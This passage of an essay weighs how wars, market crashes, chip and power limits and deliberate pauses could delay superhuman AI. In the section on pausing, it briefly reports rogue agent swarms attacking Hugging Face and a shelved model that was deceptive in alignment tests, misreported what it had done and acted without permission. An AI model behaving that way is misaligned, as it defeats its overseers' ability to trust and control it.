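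A disjunctive forecast comes true if any one of several routes succeeds, and it has the opposite weakness. In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, the forum writer TFD points out that someone who slightly overestimates the chance of each of many routes will greatly overestimate the total. Ten independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each give a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, but if each really has a 5 per cent chance, the total is 40 per cent. TFD adds that people seldom calculate the total, and may just call the case disjunctive as if that made the outcome likely.

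The routes to superhuman computers are also far from independent. Competing laboratories often use similar methods and buy chips from the same suppliers. If ten routes all need a steady supply of chips, and the chance of having one is 50 per cent, the chance that at least one route succeeds cannot exceed 50 per cent. A second laboratory protects well against a bad research decision at the first, but does little to help if a war destroys the factories both of them need.

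### Delay and defeat

Sanders explained that a disruption in the 2043 paper only had to be severe enough to delay AGI beyond 2043, not to make it impossible, as some readers had thought. He said the risk looked high partly because he expected AGI, if it came by 2043, to come near the end of the period, when there would be little time to recover. The same disruptions would lower the odds less in a forecast with a later deadline.

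Suppose superhuman computers would arrive in 2032 if nothing went wrong. Five independent setbacks are possible, and each has a 50 per cent chance of happening and would delay the arrival by eight years. On average, two and a half of them occur, which adds 20 years and makes the expected date 2052. If all five occur, the date is 2072.

| Setbacks that occur | Arrival | Chance | Chance of arrival by that year |
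|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2032 | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 2040 | 16% | 19% |
| 2 | 2048 | 31% | 50% |
| 3 | 2056 | 31% | 81% |
| 4 | 2064 | 16% | 97% |
| 5 | 2072 | 3% | 100% |

The machines arrive in 2032 only if the project avoids every setback, and the chance of that is 0.5⁵, or 3 per cent. Anyone who announces 2032 as the expected date is therefore assuming that everything will go right. But the 3 per cent is the chance of arrival by 2032, not of arrival this century, which is certain in this example even if everything goes wrong.

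The example's date looks safely within the century because, without setbacks, it leaves 68 years to spare. Five setbacks could push it past 2100 only if they averaged more than 13 years each. If each setback lasted eight years, it would take nine. For an even chance of that many, there would have to be 17 possible setbacks, each with a 50 per cent chance of happening. If the date without setbacks were 2070 instead, the original five possible setbacks would push it past 2100 in 19 per cent of cases.

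The delays may also overlap. A war and a depression that would each delay arrival by eight years could delay it by only eight in total if they happened together. If setbacks cause one another, the earliest and latest dates become more likely. If there were an even chance that all five occurred or none did, the expected date would still be 2052, but the chance of arrival in 2032 would be 50 per cent rather than 3.

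A permanent setback changes the forecast for the century much more. Suppose one of the five setbacks, if it occurred, would end the work permanently, such as through human extinction or a lasting ban. The chance of arrival in 2032 would still be 3 per cent, because that date already required avoiding all five. But the chance of arrival this century would fall from 100 to 50 per cent, and extra time would not raise it.

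A forecaster could no longer give an expected date, because in half the cases the machines never arrive. The average date in the other cases would be 2048, because only four setbacks remain to cause delays. That is four years earlier than before, even though the machines are now half as likely to arrive.

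## Which setbacks could delay or stop it, and which have happened?

So far, setbacks have delayed AI research but not ended it, even in two periods when its methods stalled and its funders left.

### The AI winters

Researchers call those periods AI winters. By the mid-1960s the American government had spent about $20 million on machine translation, mainly from Russian. A committee of seven scientists reported in 1966 that human translators were faster, cheaper and more accurate, and the government cut its support drastically. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that no part of AI had delivered what its researchers had promised. He stressed that the number of possibilities a program must search multiplies with every step, so a method that solves a simple problem can be useless on a real one. The British government then ended support for AI research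 at most universities.

Funding returned around 1980 for expert systems, which apply hand-written if–then rules to a narrow field. Many ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for Lisp, then AI's main programming language. Manufacturers had built perhaps 7,000 of these machines by 1988, but by then cheaper general-purpose workstations could do the same work. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, and one of the best-known manufacturers, a company called Lisp Machines, went bankrupt. The expert systems' rules were also expensive to maintain, and the systems failed on cases nobody had foreseen.

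Two leading researchers, Roger Schank and John McDermott, had warned of this in 1984. They described a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders, until serious research ends. Serious research never quite ended. A few groups kept working on neural networks, which learn from examples without hand-written rules. In 1986 three researchers popularised the training method that such networks still use, and in 2012 a network trained on two graphics cards won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

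That victory came 25 years after the crash of 1987, but lack of money explains only part of the gap. The winning network needed more than a million labelled images, as well as processors that nobody could buy cheaply in the 1990s. Steady funding would probably have brought the victory forward by years, but not by all 25.

### The end of faster clocks

Chipmakers suffered a different kind of setback around 2005. Until then, most programs ran faster on each new generation of processors without anyone having to rewrite them, thanks to a rule that the engineer Robert Dennard described in 1974. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to

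capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

Suppose engineers make a transistor 30 per cent smaller in each direction. Its capacitance and voltage also fall by 30 per cent, and it can switch about 1.4 times as fast. It uses about half as much power in half the area, so the chip gets no hotter. But voltage cannot keep falling, because transistors need a minimum voltage to switch, and they leak more current as they shrink. If voltage stays the same, each transistor uses as much power as before in half the area, so the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation.

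*Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) dates the end of Dennard's rule to 2005, and *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) dates it to about 2006. Intel had already cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor because it would have needed awkward cooling, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014). Intel's clock speeds had risen 760-fold, from 5 megahertz in 1978 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. A forecaster who extended that trend in 2004 would have predicted about 600 gigahertz by 2024, roughly 100 times the 6.2 gigahertz that Intel's fastest chip reached that year.

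Manufacturers responded by putting several processor cores on each chip and by turning to accelerators such as graphics chips, which, according to *BACKUS* (2019), run at lower frequencies but have far more cores. For ordinary programs, this was a poor substitute. *Thermodynamic Computing* notes that multicore chips could not match the old doubling of performance every 18 to 24 months. A program whose steps must run in order gains nothing from extra cores.

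Neural networks gained enormously because most of their arithmetic can run in parallel. AI came out of the setback better equipped than before, partly by luck, since graphics chips were available only because people had bought them for video games. Other technologies have stalled with no such replacement. Airline passengers, for example, fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s.

### The market fall of 2026

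AI now depends far more on investors than on governments. The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American stock index, peaked on 6 October 2026 and then fell. On 5 November it lost 5.5 per cent, its worst day since April 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $450 billion in market value, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm, Pushing Nasdaq to Its Worst Session* (2026). Investors worried about rising interest rates and about whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reports that by 25 November an index of chip companies was 43 per cent below its June record.

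When share prices fall, new computers become harder to pay for, though existing ones keep running. The companies most at risk are the "neoclouds", which borrow heavily to build data centres and rent out the capacity. CNA reports that the yield on bonds from one of them, CoreWeave, rose to almost 18 per cent. At that rate, a company would pay almost $180 million a year in interest on every billion dollars it borrowed, for chips that may be outdated within a few years. The larger laboratories are exposed too. Shares in SoftBank, a major backer of OpenAI, fell 14 per cent in one night on fears that OpenAI would find it harder to raise money.

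Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30 per cent of the data centre capacity due to open in the United States in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). If yearly additions were growing 2.5-fold a year, losing 30 per cent of them would delay the build-out by only about five months.

Past crashes also suggest a delay rather than a halt. The Nasdaq fell by 78 per cent between 2000 and 2002, yet the number of internet users more than doubled between 2000 and 2005. In 2022 the Nasdaq fell by a third and Nvidia lost half its value, but OpenAI trained GPT-4 and launched ChatGPT that year. The 2022 comparison is weaker, because AI then cost far less and relied less on debt. Chip sales were still growing strongly in the autumn of 2026, and revenue from AMD's data centre business more than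 doubled, but these sales partly reflect orders placed before market sentiment changed.

### Electricity, buildings and chips

Even with unlimited money, companies would need years to build what they have planned. Epoch AI's latest figures show how fast the industry has been growing:

| Quantity | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 9 months |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 7 months |
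| Electrical power of the largest data centre | 10 months |

The first two figures come from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and the third from Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The compute used to train leading models has grown faster still. In an analysis of power demand, Epoch AI expected it to keep rising four- to fivefold a year, doubling every five or six months. Training can outgrow the supply of chips only by taking a larger share of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, so even using all of it would give them only about four times as much.

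Electricity sets another limit. One data center campus in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach 1.2 gigawatts in 2026. If the power demand of the largest site started there and kept doubling every ten months, a single site would need 22.5 gigawatts by mid-2030, as much as the world's largest power station, the Three Gorges Dam in China, can produce. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, but that doesn't reduce the total power they need.

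Most estimates suggest that the growth can last until about 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* calculated that planned campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts would support training runs 500 to 15,000 times as large as GPT-4's. *AI in 2030*, also from Epoch AI, extends the trend to models that cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and considers this affordable if the laboratories' revenue continues to triple every year. After 2030, it becomes doubtful whether there will be enough money and energy for further growth.

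Growth in computing power may slow before it reaches any hard limit, because larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says that the Abilene campus takes two years from the start of construction to reach 1.2 gigawatts, while Meta's Hyperion takes four to five years to reach more than 1.5 gigawatts. Expanding an existing chip factory takes about two years. With such lead times, a company must commit money to the next data centre before it knows whether the last one paid off.

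*Slowdown After 2028* projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly once spending can no longer multiply. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a thousandfold increase takes less than five years. At a pace 3.5 times slower, it takes 16 years, so one that began in 2028 would finish in 2044. That would seriously disappoint anyone who expects superhuman computers by 2030, but more than half of the century would remain.

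An interruption to chip making would come with less warning. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes roughly nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips, including most of those used for AI. After Taiwan's strongest earthquake in 25 years, in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 per cent of its equipment running again within ten hours. A Chinese invasion or blockade could halt production for far longer. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, so replacing the Taiwanese plants would take at least several years, even if the engineers escaped. Existing chips would keep working, though some would wear out. Losing the Taiwanese plants would stop growth in compute for years, but other countries could eventually rebuild the industry.

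### Slowing down on purpose

Since the summer of 2026, AI companies have also delayed some of their own work. After a swarm of agents running on its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. New safeguards add an average of 20 per cent to the computing needed for some parts of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Even if this applied to all training, it would delay progress by only about six weeks, assuming training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Anthropic had paused some of its training by early September, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

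On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had been more deceptive than its predecessor in alignment tests, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and had gone ahead with tasks without permission, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited only weeks longer for a new model.

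Many people inside the companies want to be able to slow down much more. In July, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking for American support for an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not begin one immediately. The signatories wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

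In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to make AI safer. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him, but the American and Chinese governments did not. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader, Xi Jinping, spoke of a "Cold War playbook".

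Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei proposed legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. Such a rule would matter most in a runaway like Solomonoff's speed explosion, where the time between doublings shrinks towards zero. A 60-day wait before each doubling would still allow up to about six doublings a year, or 64-fold growth, and a 90-day wait would allow up to four, or 16-fold growth. If each generation already took a year, the wait would lengthen it by a quarter at most.

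Anthropic has begun testing a shorter delay on itself. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company now waits 14 days before using a new model in research on the next one's capabilities, and has postponed the main training of its next leading model from November to January.

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. All three would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because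 authoritarian states might build the technology first.

Scientists and governments have held back technologies before, both briefly and for decades. In 1974 biologists agreed to suspend some gene-splicing experiments, and most of the work resumed under safety rules after a conference the next year. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 and kept the ban for more than fifty years. But few people stood to gain much from breaking that ban, whereas a country that secretly built a superintelligence might gain a great deal.

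Enforcement would also become harder with time. Inspectors can find a data centre with a million chips, but if algorithms kept tripling in efficiency every year, the same training would need only 17 chips ten years later. A ban would slow that progress by restricting research, but it could prevent superhuman computers only if nearly every country capable of building them kept enforcing it for generations. A national ban or a short pause would only delay them.

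People who want a slowdown do not see it as something going wrong. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beneath the July letter that going slower would give people "much-needed time to make it go well". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out ways to delay the most capable systems to reduce the risk of human extinction. Some of the same people wrote *AI 2027*, so the best-known forecasters of a fast singularity are also trying to postpone it. They can hardly be assuming a good outcome, though their forecast dates may not allow for the delays they hope to cause.

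Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, favour preparing for a slowdown but warn that it could delay new cures and cheap robotic labour. Others think the companies are doing too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence, and that Amodei never explains why he believes it can be built safely. This gives some support to the charge that optimists take a good outcome for granted, although Amodei's optimism depends on developers taking precautions.

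### War, disease and disasters caused by AI

Recent disasters did not visibly slow AI. The pandemic shrank the world economy by about 3 per cent in 2020, but chip sales rose by about 7 per cent as people worked from home. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, two Ukrainian companies that supplied about half of the purified neon used in chip making had to stop production. Chipmakers used their stocks and found other suppliers, and ChatGPT was released nine months after the invasion.

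These events were mild compared with what could happen. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts about disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and about extinction. The table gives their median estimates of the chance of each by 2100, with superforecasters first.

| Cause | Kills over a tenth of humanity | Extinction |
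|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% / 8% | 0.07% / 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% / 3% | 0.01% / 1% |
| AI | 2% / 12% | 0.4% / 3% |
| Any cause | 9% / 20% | 1% / 6% |

Only extinction, or a collapse from which industry never recovers, would certainly end the work. A nuclear war could set it back by decades by destroying chip factories, power grids and universities. Japan's economy regained its pre-war output about ten years after 1945, but it had American help and a mostly intact world to trade with. The table also leaves out the most relevant war, a conflict over Taiwan, which might kill far less than a tenth of humanity and still halt the supply of advanced chips.

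Some disasters caused by AI would not stop its development. If superhuman machines took control from people or killed them, the forecast that such machines would exist would have come true. A smaller accident is more likely to delay or stop AI development. In September Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These agents would be as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable.

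Governments might respond to an AI accident as they did to nuclear accidents, and work could stop in one country for a generation while it continued in another. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the American regulator approved no new reactor construction until 2012, although rising costs had already discouraged many orders. France kept building reactors throughout the 1980s.

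### Progress in spite of setbacks

By December 2026, machines had proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove, despite several setbacks in the history of AI. Funders withdrew twice, early methods failed, and processors stopped getting faster in the old way. Critics are right that a future without setbacks would be unusually lucky, but past progress did not need such luck. A forecast based on the field's whole history already takes several bad decades into account.

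This record is biased, however, because people look back more at technologies that recovered, such as AI, than at those that did not, such as supersonic airliners. AI's setbacks also came when the field was small and cheap. In 1990 a university group could survive on a modest grant, which would not cover the cost of training a leading model today.

The steepest part of the curve also came in unusually good conditions. Since 2012 investors have put in ever larger sums, and factories in Taiwan have supplied more and more chips without a long interruption. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, about 90 times as much. Another 90-fold rise would take the company to $3.6 trillion a year, or roughly 3 per cent of the world's output. Forecasters who extend the last three years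 of progress to 2030 are therefore relying on a good deal going right. Someone who expects superhuman computers by 2100 can allow for a crash, a war over Taiwan and a long pause, as long as none of them becomes permanent.
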